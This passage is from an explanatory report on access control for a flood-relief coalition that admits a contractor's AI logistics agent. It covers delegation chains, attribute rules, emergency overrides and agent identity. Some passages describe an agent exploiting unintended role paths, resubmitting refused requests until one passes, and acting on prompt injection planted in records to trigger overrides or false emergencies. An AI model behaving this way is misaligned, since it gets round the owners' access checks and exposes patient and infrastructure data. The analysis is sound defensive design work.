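Instead of making one agreement, members can each state whom they trust. Freudenthal, Pesin and colleagues (2001) designed dRBAC, a distributed form of role-based access control, for coalitions whose members recognise no common authority. Every organisation, person and machine has its own key and can define its own roles. For example, County.supply belongs to the county and is a different role from Charity.supply.

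A delegation passes some of one principal's authority to another. In dRBAC it has the form

`[Subject → Object] Issuer`

and means that the issuer gives the subject the role named as the object. If the issuer owns that role, its signature is sufficient. Otherwise the issuer must show that it has the right to assign the role, which an apostrophe marks. With `[Charity → County.supply'] County`, for example, the county allows the charity to give County.supply to others. When the charity does so, it makes what Freudenthal and colleagues call a third-party delegation. A verifier accepts this only together with a supporting chain of delegations that leads back to the county.

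The county could instead connect one role to another with `[Charity.logistics → County.supply] County`. Everyone the charity put in its logistics role would then automatically get the county's role. This requires less work, but a charity that added 40 drivers to the logistics role for its own purposes would give them all access to county data, perhaps without noticing. With the right of assignment, the charity has to name County.supply each time it grants that role.

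Delegations can also include numeric limits. Freudenthal and colleagues give the example of a traveller who uses an airport network, AirNet, through a partnership with her internet provider. AirNet's own members get a bandwidth of 200, 50 MB of storage and 60 hours a month. The partnership's delegation caps bandwidth at 100, subtracts 20 MB of storage and sets the hours to 10, so she gets a bandwidth of 100, 30 MB of storage and 10 hours. The design is meant to ensure that nobody can pass on a higher level of access than they have, a rule known as attenuation. It restricts how limits combine along a chain of delegations, for instance by taking the smallest value or multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1.

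A chain of delegations can become invalid after a verifier accepts it, so the dRBAC software subscribes to the status of every delegation in the chain. If an issuer withdraws one, the verifier is notified and can look for another valid chain or end the access. Freudenthal and colleagues had built a version with one central store of delegations and were still developing the distributed version that a coalition of equal partners would need.

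### From the county to the contractor's agent

Suppose the hospital group agrees to show supply planners how many patients it is moving to each shelter, without their names. Khurana and colleagues describe a similar compromise in a medical research coalition, where hospitals open their patient databases but withhold names and social security numbers. In dRBAC, the logistics agent's access to these counts could rest on three delegations:

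- The hospital group signs `[County.supply → Hospital.transferCounts with Hospital.perHour <= 60] Hospital`. Anyone with the county's supply role may read the counts, up to 60 times an hour.
- The county signs `[Charity → County.supply'] County`. The charity may assign the supply role.
- The charity signs `[Agent → County.supply] Charity`, with an expiry date 72 hours away. The contractor's agent now has the supply role.

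When the agent asks for the counts, the verifier at the hospital works through the chain:

1. It checks that the agent controls the private key that matches the public key in the charity's delegation. Otherwise anyone with a copy of the delegation could use it.
2. It checks the charity's signature and the expiry date. The charity does not own County.supply, so its signature is not enough.
3. It looks for proof that the charity may assign the role and finds the county's delegation. The county does own the role, so this part of the chain ends here.
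4. It checks the hospital's own delegation, which connects County.supply to Hospital.transferCounts. The hospital owns the second role, so the chain is complete.
5. It applies the limit of 60 requests an hour and subscribes to the status of all three delegations.

If any check fails, the verifier refuses the request. The hospital needs only two keys in advance, its own and the county's. These are its trust anchors, the keys a verifier accepts from the start and uses to check everything else. The hospital can get the charity's key from the county's delegation, and the agent's key from the charity's delegation.

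This lets the agent join without a meeting of all four members, but the hospital had no say in the choice of contractor. It trusted the county, which trusted the charity. The hospital could demand a limit on the length of delegation chains, and Freudenthal and colleagues say that dRBAC could support one. But they doubt that anyone can choose a sensible limit, and prefer to make members register further delegations where others can inspect them.

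The charity's delegation has no apostrophe, so the agent cannot assign the supply role to another agent, though it could still read the counts and send them on. To cap the agent at 20 requests an hour, the charity would need another delegation from the hospital allowing it to set that limit.

### Trusting organisations one has never met

In this chain, the county had to know the charity and name it, which becomes difficult when dozens of relief groups arrive in one night. *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) describes RT, a family of policy languages designed for rapidly changing coalitions. RT lets an organisation trust strangers based on attributes that others have certified. An RT role is a set of members, and A.R means the role R that A defines. RT has four basic rules, each written with an arrow that points left, from the members to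 the role that gains them.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A.R ← D | D is a member of A.R |
| A.R ← B.R₁ | Every member of B.R₁ is a member of A.R |
| A.R ← A.R₁.R₂ | If B is a member of A.R₁, every member of B.R₂ is a member of A.R |
| A.R ← B₁.R₁ ∩ B₂.R₂ | Anyone who is a member of both B₁.R₁ and B₂.R₂ is a member of A.R |

The third rule makes trust in strangers possible. Li and colleagues illustrate it with an online publisher, EPub, that gives a discount to people who are both students and preferred customers. Alice qualifies as follows:

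1. An accrediting board certifies her university: ABU.accredited ← StateU. EPub accepts the board's judgement: EPub.university ← ABU.accredited. StateU is therefore a member of EPub.university.
2. StateU certifies Alice as a student: StateU.stuID ← Alice. EPub accepts student certificates from any university it recognises: EPub.student ← EPub.university.stuID. Alice is therefore a member of EPub.student.
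3. Alice belongs to the engineering society IEEE: IEEE.member ← Alice. EPub's parent organisation counts IEEE members as preferred customers, and EPub follows its parent: EOrg.preferred ← IEEE.member and EPub.preferred ← EOrg.preferred. Alice is therefore a member of EPub.preferred.
4. EPub gives the discount to anyone in both groups: EPub.disct ← EPub.preferred ∩ EPub.student. Alice gets the discount.

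EPub did not have to know about Alice or her university beforehand. The county could likewise admit agents it does not already know by using two rules, County.relief ← Registry.accredited and County.supply ← County.relief.logisticsAgent. The supply role would then be open to any logistics agent vouched for by a relief organisation in a national registry.

For this to work, every relief organisation has to mean the same thing by "logisticsAgent". Li and colleagues propose published vocabularies that define each role name and explain when to issue a credential for it. Somebody would have to write such a vocabulary for emergency work and persuade relief organisations to use it.

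RT also has no negative rules, so the county cannot write "every accredited charity except this one". To apply an exception, a verifier would need complete information, which it rarely has in a distributed network. Using only positive rules has a safety benefit, because a missing credential can cause a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken grant. However, it rules out the usual form of separation of duty, which bars anyone in one role from holding another. An extension of RT instead requires two different principals, one from each role, to act together. Two instances of the contractor's agent with separate keys would apparently meet this requirement.

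Other designs rely less on chains. In a two-tier scheme for multi-agency response teams, each agency runs a coordinator service that authenticates outsiders, creates roles and encrypts documents so that each role can read only its own parts. The agency can then admit a new partner, such as a charity, through that one service. Another design, for linked platforms of monitoring agents that are conventional programs, adds coalition management to organisation-based access control. In that model, each organisation writes its own rules about roles, activities and circumstances. Both designs let members keep their internal policies, but the members still have to decide whom to admit and what to share.

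### Paths that nobody intended

Agreements that are safe one by one can be unsafe together. Suppose members of the flood network agree on three connections between roles:

- County volunteers can act as supply planners at the charity, because they help with planning.
- The charity's supply planners can act as transport clerks at the hospital, because they arrange vehicles.
- The hospital's transport clerks can act as dispatchers at the county, because ambulances need clear roads.

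Each pair of organisations has a good reason for its connection. Together, though, these connections let a county volunteer who is only allowed to read shelter counts in the county's system go through the charity and the hospital and return with a county dispatcher's permissions. A volunteer would probably never try this, but an AI agent that searches for any available way to complete its task might find the path without malicious intent.

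In the 1990s, Gong and Qian set two conditions for connecting organisations safely. Any access that a member permits internally must remain permitted after the connection (the autonomy condition), and any access it forbids internally must remain forbidden (the security condition). The volunteer's path violates the security condition. Gong and Qian also proved that finding the largest set of connections that meets both conditions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

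*Secure Collaboration in Mediator-Free Environments* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2005) points out practical difficulties even when the network is small enough for the calculation. Someone all members trust has to see every member's policy and repeat the calculation whenever a member joins, leaves or changes a rule. The result can also be unfair. Removing the connection from the hospital to the county would break the loop, but only the hospital's staff would lose access.

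Shehab and colleagues would keep all the connections and check the path at every request. Each request includes a list of the roles its sender has taken on during the session, and each organisation along the way signs the list so that nobody can add or delete an entry unnoticed. The organisation that receives the request makes three checks:

- It has agreed to a connection from the sender's current role to the requested one.
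- The requested role does not form a forbidden combination with any earlier role on the list.
- If the list already includes one of its own roles, the requested role must not give more access than that one.

The volunteer's request fails the third check because the county sees that the session began in a junior county role. A hospital clerk whose session began at the hospital can still act as a dispatcher. The county only needs to know its own policy and the connections it takes part in.

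This protection covers only a single session. The list is reset when an agent starts a new session, even if the agent has stored what it read, or when another instance takes over the work. Information can also spread without any change of role. For example, the logistics agent might copy the hospital's transfer counts into a dispatch order that people without access to the hospital's system can read.

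In *Common Representation of Information Flows for Dynamic Coalitions*, Mozolevsky and Fitzgerald (2010) address this second problem by directly analysing how information moves. They translate each member's policy into a graph whose arrows represent permitted reads and writes, and then combine the graphs. If the combined graph included the agent's permissions, it would show a path from the hospital's data to the charity's drivers, whatever the roles were called. The method assumes that all members use the same names for the same resources. It also requires someone to assemble the combined graph, and the utility may not want to reveal to that person who can reach its substation maps.

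### Negotiating before the flood

The main objection to all these designs is that agreement takes time. Khurana and Gligor consider negotiation without automated tools slow and error-prone even among five to ten organisations, because the number of resources and rounds can be large. They also expect members to renegotiate when an organisation joins or leaves. Mozolevsky and Fitzgerald add that membership has to stay constant while organisations convert their policies, and that a working coalition cannot stop operating for this. Delegations ease the problem because the hospital can sign its own without waiting for the utility. But the hospital still has to decide what to sign, and its lawyers may not finish their work before the flood ends.

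Neighbouring organisations can do much of this work in advance. The county, the hospital group and the utility know they will have to cooperate in the next flood. They could agree on role names, exchange public keys and sign the delegation from County.supply to Hospital.transferCounts years ahead, and leave the supply role empty until it is needed. When the flood came, only the county's delegation to the charity and the charity's delegation to the agent would still need to be signed. Preparation would also shorten the 84-minute set-up that Bobba and colleagues timed, because generating the joint key took 41 of those minutes. A member that joined later would still need a share of a new key.

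Agreements that stand for years can accumulate permissions that nobody needs any more, such as a forgotten delegation from an earlier flood. Mozolevsky and Fitzgerald warn that dRBAC is still prone to this problem. Expiry dates and regular exercises would help, but would add administrative work between emergencies.

Members also cannot prepare for a need they did not foresee. For example, a shelter might lose power at night, and the agent might need to know which substation supplies it. If the members' agreement covers only shelter counts, road closures and patient numbers, the utility's duty officer cannot use it to decide whether to share that information.

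## Attributes, circumstances and emergency overrides

Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), the policy decision point checks each request as it arrives against rules about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, the utility could prepare for a power cut by writing a rule that allows access to a substation map whenever the substation serves a shelter without power.

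### Deciding from facts

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, define ABAC for US federal agencies. Their definition amounts to a function:

decision = f(subject attributes, resource attributes, action, environment conditions)

An attribute is a name with a value, such as "district = Riverside". Subject attributes describe the requester, such as its role or when it was admitted. Resource attributes include the owner and the type of data. Environment conditions, such as the current time or threat level, are independent of the subject and the resource. The action is one of a fixed set of operations, such as read or edit. A program can be a subject if it acts for a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation, so the logistics agent can be a subject.

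A county rule for planning data might look like this:

permit if subject.role = supply planner
and resource.tag = shelter demand
and action = read
and time − subject.admitted ≤ 72 hours

Hu and colleagues treat older schemes as special cases of ABAC. An access list uses only the requester's identity, and RBAC uses only the role.

The county's rule names no particular agent. Hu and colleagues consider this one of ABAC's main benefits, because an owner can write a rule before knowing who will request access. If a second charity joined, its agent would get access without anyone editing the rule. But if the contractor started ten instances with the same attributes, all ten would get access too. Hu and colleagues also warn that accountability can suffer if the system does not link each request to a specific user.

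### Roles as an upper limit

An organisation can combine roles and attributes. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) argue that this can work well for distributed and rapidly changing applications. Attributes can determine which role a user gets, so that the doctor on shift automatically becomes the duty physician. The role can also be one attribute among several, as in the county's rule.

In another hybrid, the role sets the most a user can do and attributes narrow it. *RABAC* (2012) develops this version and gives the example of a doctor who may view only their own patients' records. With roles alone, the hospital would need a separate doctor role for each patient. In the hybrid it needs one doctor role and a filter that compares the doctor's name with the record. If s is a session, the result is

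allowed(s) = { p ∈ permissions(s) : p passes every filter that applies to it }

In the flood network, a "relief logistics" role could allow an agent to read all substation maps, with a filter that limits it to maps of flooded districts. Even if the filter were wrong, the agent could do no more than the role allows. But a filter cannot add permissions the role does not include, even when the agent urgently needs them.

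### When the owners disagree

Suppose the members write four rules for the logistics agent, whose role is supply planner. The network tags both shelter counts and patient transfer lists as "shelter demand", because transfers change what a shelter needs.

| Rule | Author | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | County | Permit | A supply planner reads data tagged "shelter demand" within 72 hours of admission |
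| C2 | County | Permit | A supply planner issues a dispatch order that a county officer has approved, within 72 hours of admission |
| H1 | Hospital | Deny | Anyone outside the hospital's staff reads a patient transfer list |
| U1 | Utility | Permit | A supply planner reads a map of a substation in the flood area within 72 hours of admission |

C1 and H1 contradict each other, so the decision point also needs a rule for combining them. XACML, a standard language for attribute-based policies, offers several. Under deny-overrides, one denial outweighs any number of permissions, and permit-overrides does the reverse. The agent now makes four requests, the first three in hour 10.

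| Request | Rules that apply | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read shelter counts | C1 permits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the patient transfer list | C1 permits, H1 denies | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a substation map outside the flood area | None | Refused | Refused |
| Issue an approved dispatch order in hour 73 | None | Refused | Refused |

The combining rule changes the access decision only for the patient transfer list. Permit-overrides would let the county open the hospital's records, although each member is supposed to keep the final say over its own resources. In *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context*, Su and Biennier (2018) choose deny-overrides for data merged from several providers because every provider has to approve.

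The policy enforcement point blocks anything that no rule permits, so the last two requests fail even though no rule forbids them. The agent may have drafted the dispatch order in hour 71 and obtained the officer's approval in hour 72, but C2 no longer applies when the agent tries to issue the order.

Su and Biennier list other ways to combine rules, which would treat the patient transfer list as follows:

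- **Majority:** The county and the hospital have one vote each. If the charity added a permission of its own, the hospital would lose two to one.
- **Order:** The first applicable rule decides, so the answer depends on whose rules come first.
- **Consensus:** The county and the hospital disagree, so there is no decision and the agent gets no access.
- **Specificity:** The narrower rule wins. But H1 covers a narrower set of data and C1 a narrower set of requesters, so it is unclear which rule that is.

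Deny-overrides suits the flood network best, but within a single member's policy it can block access that the member meant to grant. If the hospital wrote "deny everyone" and then "permit hospital staff", deny-overrides would deny access to its own nurses. *Towards a Formal Model of Privacy-Sensitive Dynamic Coalitions* (Bab and Sarrouh, 2012) mentions a similar case, in which a chemical company's permission to use its own production plan takes effect only under permit-overrides. Because XACML combines rules into policies and then combines the policies, the hospital could use permit-overrides for its own rules while the network used deny-overrides between members.

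A denial can also block work that the coalition has agreed to do. In Bab and Sarrouh's example, the chemical company hires a second company to analyse hazards. The law requires the second company to confirm that the production plan follows its recommendations, but the chemical company's policy stops outsiders from reading the plan, so the process deadlocks. Bab and Sarrouh found the deadlock by running a formal model of the process before anyone built the system. The flood network would have the same problem if the hospital had to check every medical delivery but the county denied outsiders access to dispatch orders.

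### Policy as a graph

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a standard that stores attribute-based policy as a single graph. Users connect to user attributes, such as "supply planner". Resources connect to resource attributes, which in turn belong to policy classes. An association links a user attribute to a resource attribute and lists the operations it allows. If the county and the hospital each had a policy class, NGAC would handle the request for the patient transfer list like this:

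1. The list belongs to "shelter demand" in the county's class and to "patient records" in the hospital's class.
2. In the county's class, an association lets supply planners read "shelter demand". The agent is a supply planner, so this class allows the request.
3. In the hospital's class, only hospital staff have an association with "patient records". The graph contains no path from the agent to the list through this class.
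4. NGAC requires permission in every policy class that contains the resource, so the agent does not get the list.

The members therefore do not have to choose between deny-overrides and permit-overrides in this case. But if someone removed the list from the hospital's class, the county's permission would be enough to allow access. The hospital would need to control both its own rules and where its data sit in the graph.

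*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft proposing a project on agents inside enterprises, describes NGAC as suitable for AI agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policy changes triggered by events. For example, the end of the flood could automatically remove every association that supply planners have. The draft does not report a test. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work and lists least privilege for unpredictable agents among its open questions.

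### Checks that continue during use

A check made only before access begins can miss later changes. If the agent opened a live feed of shelter counts in hour 71, it could still be receiving data in hour 75. Usage control, which Park and Sandhu set out in 2004, addresses this by allowing checks before and during use. Its decisions depend on the attributes of the subject and the resource, on conditions in the environment, and on obligations, which are actions the subject must perform. Using a resource can also change attributes such as a customer's account balance or the number of unused items left, according to Su and Biennier's summary.

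For the live feed, the county could set three requirements:

- **Before access:** The agent must be a supply planner within its 72 hours.
- **During access:** The system checks every minute that the agent's time has not run out and that the shelter is still open. If either check fails, the feed stops.
- **Obligation:** The contractor must delete its copies within a day of the end of the feed.

Obligations are the hardest of these to enforce. Su and Biennier give the example of a right to read client data that comes with a duty to delete the data within ten days. They treat obligations as conditions because the provider needs a guarantee, before granting the right, that they will be met. When the duty must be carried out later, on someone else's servers, the provider may have to accept a promise instead. Stopping the feed also doesn't remove numbers the agent has already copied into its plan.

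In Su and Biennier's design, a provider can mark a rule as applying only to its direct partner or to everyone who receives the data during the joint process. The second setting would extend the county's rule to the charity's drivers, but only if the drivers' software recognised and applied it.

### Temporary rules for an emergency

Guglielmi (2014), in *A Framework in Support of Emergency Management for Specified and Unspecified Emergencies*, describes SHARE, a system that turns on temporary rules when it detects an emergency. An emergency has four parts:

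emergency = (start event, end event, timeout, identifier)

The end event is optional, and the timeout ends the emergency if no end event arrives. The identifier separates one case from another. In Guglielmi's medical example, an emergency starts when a patient's heart rate falls below 60 and ends when it returns to 60 or more. Suppose patient A's readings are 61, 60, 59 and 58, followed by a reading of 57 from patient B. The 59 starts an emergency for A, and the 58 has no effect because that emergency is already active. The 57 starts a separate emergency for B.

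SHARE then fills in a template for a temporary rule that lets the paramedic who answered the call read that patient's record. The system emails the patient whenever the paramedic does so. The emergency also triggers a call for an ambulance. When the emergency ends, SHARE deletes the rule.

The utility could use the same method for a shelter that loses power outside the flood area, where U1 does not apply:

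| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Start event | A shelter reports a power cut |
| End event | The utility reports that power is back |
| Timeout | 12 hours |
| Identifier | Shelter number |
| Temporary rule | Supply planners may read the map of the substation that serves this shelter |
| Obligation | Notify the utility's duty officer each time someone reads the map |

The agent would get one map within seconds, even if the duty officer was asleep, and would lose access once the power was back. This would change the answer to the third request in the worked example, provided the substation served that shelter.

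The start and end events need careful definition. In Guglielmi's example, an emergency starts at a temperature of 37 or more and ends at 39 or less, so a reading of 38 would start and end it at the same moment. SHARE can detect such simple overlaps before accepting the definition. It cannot do this for events based on averages, because their values are unknown in advance, so it handles those clashes as they occur by either discarding the reading or ignoring the signal to end the emergency. Ignoring that signal leaves the temporary rule active, so a finite timeout is important. Guglielmi's medical examples set the timeout to infinity, which would be unwise for an outside agent.

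Two emergencies at once may need a different response from either one alone. *Policies for Composed Emergencies in Support of Disaster Management* (Carminati, Ferrari and Guglielmi, 2012) allows separate rules for a combined emergency. Whoever writes these rules decides whether the rules for the individual emergencies continue, end or pause. If a chemical leak followed the flood, for instance, the network could pause the agent's permission to issue dispatch orders until specialists had marked the contaminated roads.

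The start event is also a point of attack. If the agent could edit shelter records, it could open the map by recording a false power cut, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. SHARE has administration policies that limit which data streams an emergency definition may use, so the utility could accept only readings from its own equipment as the start event. The same policies limit who can write temporary rules for which data. For example, a manager of a children's ward might be allowed to write rules only for the records of patients under 12. If a manager writes a rule that is too broad, SHARE narrows it to the permitted part where possible and warns the manager.

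The evidence for SHARE comes from a prototype. *A System for Timely and Controlled Information Sharing in Emergency Situations* (Carminati and Ferrari, 2013) reports that the prototype was efficient and scalable, and *SHARE* (Ferrari, Guglielmi and Carminati, 2013) presents a demonstration that can simulate emergencies. These results concern the software's performance and do not establish whether temporary rules written in advance would match what responders need in a real flood.

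### Emergencies that nobody planned for

The designers of SHARE also considered emergencies that nobody had described beforehand. Suppose a firefighter asks for the layout of a power plant and the system refuses, because only the plant's technicians may see it. The firefighter may be abusing the system, or may need the layout to fight a fire at the plant. Guglielmi argues that granting such a request can be worthwhile, because a leaked layout may do less damage than a late response.

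The extended system tells the two situations apart by measuring how close the request comes to satisfying an existing rule, how unusual current events are, and how similar the request is to ones it has allowed before. *Controlled information sharing for unspecified emergencies* (Carminati, Ferrari and Guglielmi, 2013) compared measures of this kind with human judgements, using requests made by people. An AI agent could submit dozens of variations of a refused request until one came close enough to a rule, so the measures would need to be tested again with agents before a network relied on them.

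An emergency override, often known as break-glass, leaves the judgement to the user. It usually works in four steps:

1. The system refuses a request under the normal rules.
2. It checks whether an override is available for this refusal.
3. It warns the user and asks for confirmation.
4. If the user confirms, it grants access and records the event for later review.

Guglielmi describes three formal versions of emergency override. Ferreira and colleagues use temporary accounts with more permissions and more detailed logging. Brucker and Petritsch assign rules to emergency levels, so a rule marked "high" has no effect until the system reaches that level. Ardagna and colleagues separate normal rules from exceptions. If a normal rule explicitly permits or denies a request, that decision stands. Otherwise the system looks for a planned exception, and if there is none, it allows the request only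 when the overall situation is critical.

Under the design of Ardagna and colleagues, the agent still could not read the patient transfer list, because H1 explicitly denies access to it. But no rule covers the dispatch order in hour 73, so in a critical situation the system would let the agent issue the order after its admission had ended. To prevent this, the county would have to write the 72-hour limit as an explicit denial.

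Guglielmi considers overrides more flexible than SHARE's planned emergency rules because they cover unforeseen cases, but less secure because users can abuse them. He also claims that planned emergency rules make abuse impossible. This is too strong, since someone could still gain access they should not have if the event that activates a rule is false or the rule is too broad.

### Should an AI agent be able to invoke an override?

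Suppose a bridge closes at three in the morning, and an ambulance convoy diverts to a school shelter. The agent has to find oxygen for some of the patients, but only the transfer list shows how many need it, and nobody at the hospital answers the phone.

The main argument for letting the agent invoke an override is speed. Guglielmi's argument about the power plant also applies, because reading a list may do less harm than leaving patients without oxygen. The agent could also limit its request to one convoy and record its reasons immediately, which a tired officer might not do.

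However, an override allows access that would normally be blocked and leaves the review until later. This works for people partly because they know they may have to justify their actions. Reid and colleagues pointed out that this deterrent does not carry over to agents. An agent's operator can still face consequences, but these come later and might not influence what the agent does during the emergency.

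Prompt injection is another risk. The agent's reason for an override comes from what it has read, so an attacker who plants "patients will die without this list" in a shelter record may give the agent a convincing reason to open the list. A person can be deceived too, but can telephone the shelter to check. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to its goal may also come to use the override routinely, and could do so hundreds of times before anyone reviewed the first case.

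These arguments rest on how agents work, because the formal override models were designed for human users. They support letting agents invoke overrides for some permissions but not others. An agent could reasonably invoke an override to reserve an extra truck, because a county officer can cancel the reservation and the county could limit the agent to one such reservation an hour. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a patient transfer list. For data like these, the agent should be able to prepare an override request that states the exact records, the reason and the duration, but a person at the hospital should confirm it. For the same reason, an employee's right to invoke an override should not pass to an agent that works through the employee's account.

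This arrangement is weak because the person may approve everything or fail to answer. The hospital can reduce the problem by preparing for foreseeable needs. For example, a temporary rule could release the number of patients who need oxygen, but not their names, whenever a convoy changes its destination. The agent would then get the number without an override.

### Different meanings for the same attribute

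Attributes, like role names, have to mean the same thing to every member. When one organisation has a "Job Lead" and another a "Task Lead", Hu and colleagues recommend standard names or a table of equivalents, managed by a central authority, but the flood network has no such authority.

Differences in what an attribute means are harder to notice than differences in its name. The county might define the flood area by its evacuation orders, while the utility defines it by the depth of the water. A substation in an evacuated but dry district would be inside the county's flood area but outside the utility's, so whether the agent can get the substation's map could depend on which definition is used.

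The network can avoid much of this by using few attributes and naming a source for each. U1 could refer to "the flood area that the county last published" instead of "the flood area". Hu and colleagues also suggest labelling an attribute with its supplier and age, so that rules can take these into account. The utility could then refuse to rely on a flood boundary more than six hours old. These measures don't settle who may vouch for an attribute.

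### Reviewing the rules before anyone uses them

Attribute rules are harder to review in advance than roles, because what a user may do depends on the circumstances at the time of the request. NIST says attribute-based access control (ABAC) may be easy to set up but complex to manage. Kuhn and colleagues add that n attributes may require up to 2ⁿ rules.

The number of cases in the flood network is still manageable. There are five resources, and the agent could try to read or change each one. Four further facts matter: whether its 72 hours have passed, whether a substation is in the flood area, whether a shelter has lost power, and whether an officer has approved an order. This gives

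5 × 2 × 2⁴ = 160 cases,

which software can check in an instant. Ten more yes-or-no facts would increase the total to 163,840. Software could still handle that number, but no official could read through the results.

Su and Biennier describe three checks that reduce the work. A coverage check looks for requests that no rule addresses, such as the one for a map outside the flood area. A conflict check would find the contradiction between C1 and H1. A dominance check finds rules that have no effect because others always override them. Under deny-overrides, for example, a new county rule letting outsiders read patient transfer lists would change nothing.

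These checks can find inconsistencies, but people still have to decide whether the rules are sensible. The hybrid that uses a role as the upper limit helps them do this. The hospital's lawyer could read the short list of permissions in the "relief logistics" role and know that no combination of circumstances would allow more under the normal rules. Temporary rules and overrides can exceed that limit, so they would need a separate list.

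### Declaring an emergency and ending it

Temporary rules and overrides both depend on someone's judgement that an emergency exists. This is true even of SHARE, which detects emergencies automatically, because people choose the start event and supply the data. In a coalition, relying on one member's judgement gives that member influence over another's resources. If the county's declaration gave access to the utility's maps, the county could obtain them by declaring an emergency too readily.

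The utility could let the county's declaration alone open maps of local distribution lines, but require its own duty officer to agree before anyone sees the main transmission network. Requiring more members to agree makes the declaration harder to abuse, but responders wait longer.

Ending an emergency may be harder than declaring one. The county has a clear reason to announce a flood, but at the end its staff are exhausted, some shelters may still be open, and nobody wants to cut off help too early. Access should therefore end at a fixed time unless each owner renews it, although it could then expire while the agent is still arranging deliveries and the duty officer is out of reach.

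Hu and colleagues note that a system can fetch attributes in advance so that it can make decisions while disconnected, but the stored attributes can go out of date. A hospital server that has stored "emergency = active" might keep applying the emergency rules for hours after the county has declared the flood over. If the server also stores an expiry time, it can stop on schedule without a connection, but it will keep applying the rules until then even if the county ends the emergency early.

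## Deciding whether to trust an agent at admission

Every access rule for the logistics agent depends on facts that someone has to establish first, such as who runs it and when the county admitted it. "Trust" usually covers four questions about these facts:

| Question | Evidence a credential can carry | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The contractor's platform confirms that a particular program holds a particular key | Whether its model, instructions or tools have changed since |
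| Who operates it? | The charity or a public register confirms that the key belongs to the contractor | Whether the contractor is competent |
| Whose authority does it carry? | The charity signs a delegation with limits and an expiry date | Whether the charity still wants the work done |
| Will it behave? | An evaluator signs a test result | What the agent will do in this flood |

The county can use a credential to answer the first three questions if it trusts whoever signed it. The last requires a prediction, which a signature cannot guarantee. Even an agent's authority can lapse unnoticed. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists a separate failure in which a system can establish an agent's identity but not whether the agent still has authority.

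### Identifying the running program

The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it. Workload identity replaces such secrets with short-lived credentials for running programs, which engineers call workloads. SPIFFE is the main specification, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, explains how SPIRE works. On the contractor's machines, it would identify the logistics agent as follows:

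1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a security chip.
2. The logistics agent asks the helper for an identity. It needs no password, because the helper serves only programs on the same machine.
3. The helper asks the operating system which program this is and how it was started.
4. If the answers match what the contractor registered, the agent receives a credential signed by the central server.

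SPIFFE works best where one organisation controls the machines. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it in production, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a rival agent identity protocol. But an outside party cannot see the agent's host, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, so the county would be relying on the contractor's word about what runs there.

Remote attestation can reduce this reliance. The contractor's machine produces signed evidence about the software it has started, a separate verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and the county bases its decision on the verifier's result. However, the county must already accept that verifier's key. Segat found no established way for organisations that distrust one another to agree on acceptable verifiers.

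*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) argues that identifying the program reveals little about an agent whose behaviour depends on its model and instructions. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a credential that binds together the developer, the code package, the operator and the context. The county would learn more from this credential, but if the language model runs on a third company's servers, checking the contractor's code package would not reveal a change to the model.

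WIMSE, a set of draft standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is meant to carry workload identity across systems. One draft links an agent's identity to its owner's. According to *AIP*, this link works between two parties but not along a chain of delegations. The draft could link the logistics agent to the contractor, but would not show that the charity had engaged the contractor.

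### Naming the person as well as the agent

When an agent acts through a user's own account, the records show only the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes delegated credentials so that a service can verify that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The credential combines the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and signatures.

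An agent's properties can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues give an example in which a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the patient's record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks a standard warning that some information was not used. If the agent's credential had included its limits, the portal could have referred the video to a person for review.

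*AI Identity* (2026) describes how a system that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect can create a token that names both the user and the agent. OAuth is a framework for giving programs limited access without sharing passwords, and OpenID Connect adds sign-in to it. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which returns a new token with the user in one field, usually called "sub", and the agent in another, called "act".

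The logistics agent does not fit this pattern neatly because it takes instructions from a different charity coordinator on each shift. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that several people share. A token issued on Friday evening might still name a coordinator who went home at midnight. The charity could issue a new token at each handover, or name the charity as the source of authority and record the coordinator separately.

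### Carrying authority between organisations

The county's servers may not recognise a token that the charity issued. In token exchange, the agent presents that token to the county's token service, which checks the charity's signature and issues a new token in the county's format. Segat notes that the owner keeps full control over whom it trusts and can add a partner without changing the databases behind the token service. However, someone normally has to register each outside issuer by hand.

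Identity chaining uses two exchanges. The agent first asks the charity's server for a statement addressed to the county, then trades that statement for a county token. The charity can therefore check the request against its own rules before issuing the statement, and the county can do the same before issuing the token.

OpenID Federation lets organisations trust each other without each pair having to register first. A trust anchor vouches for intermediate authorities, which publish signed lists of the organisations they vouch for. A server that accepts the trust anchor can follow the signatures down to an organisation it has never dealt with. Italy's digital identity wallet and Brazil's open banking scheme both use this method. Each has a national authority or scheme at the top, and emergency organisations would have to create or choose an equivalent.

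Segat considers such schemes unsuitable for unplanned encounters because they need a shared trust anchor or manual configuration in advance. He proposes extending SPIRE with token exchange, remote attestation and a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single member controls. A ledger could show every member the same list of trusted keys, but somebody would still have to decide which organisations belong on it, which is harder in a coalition than sharing the list.

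### Narrowing a token as it is passed on

An agent can pass on only part of its authority by asking a central server for a narrower token. This makes control easy, but it adds a delay and fails if the server is unreachable. The agent can instead use a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. South names two such formats, Macaroons and Biscuits.

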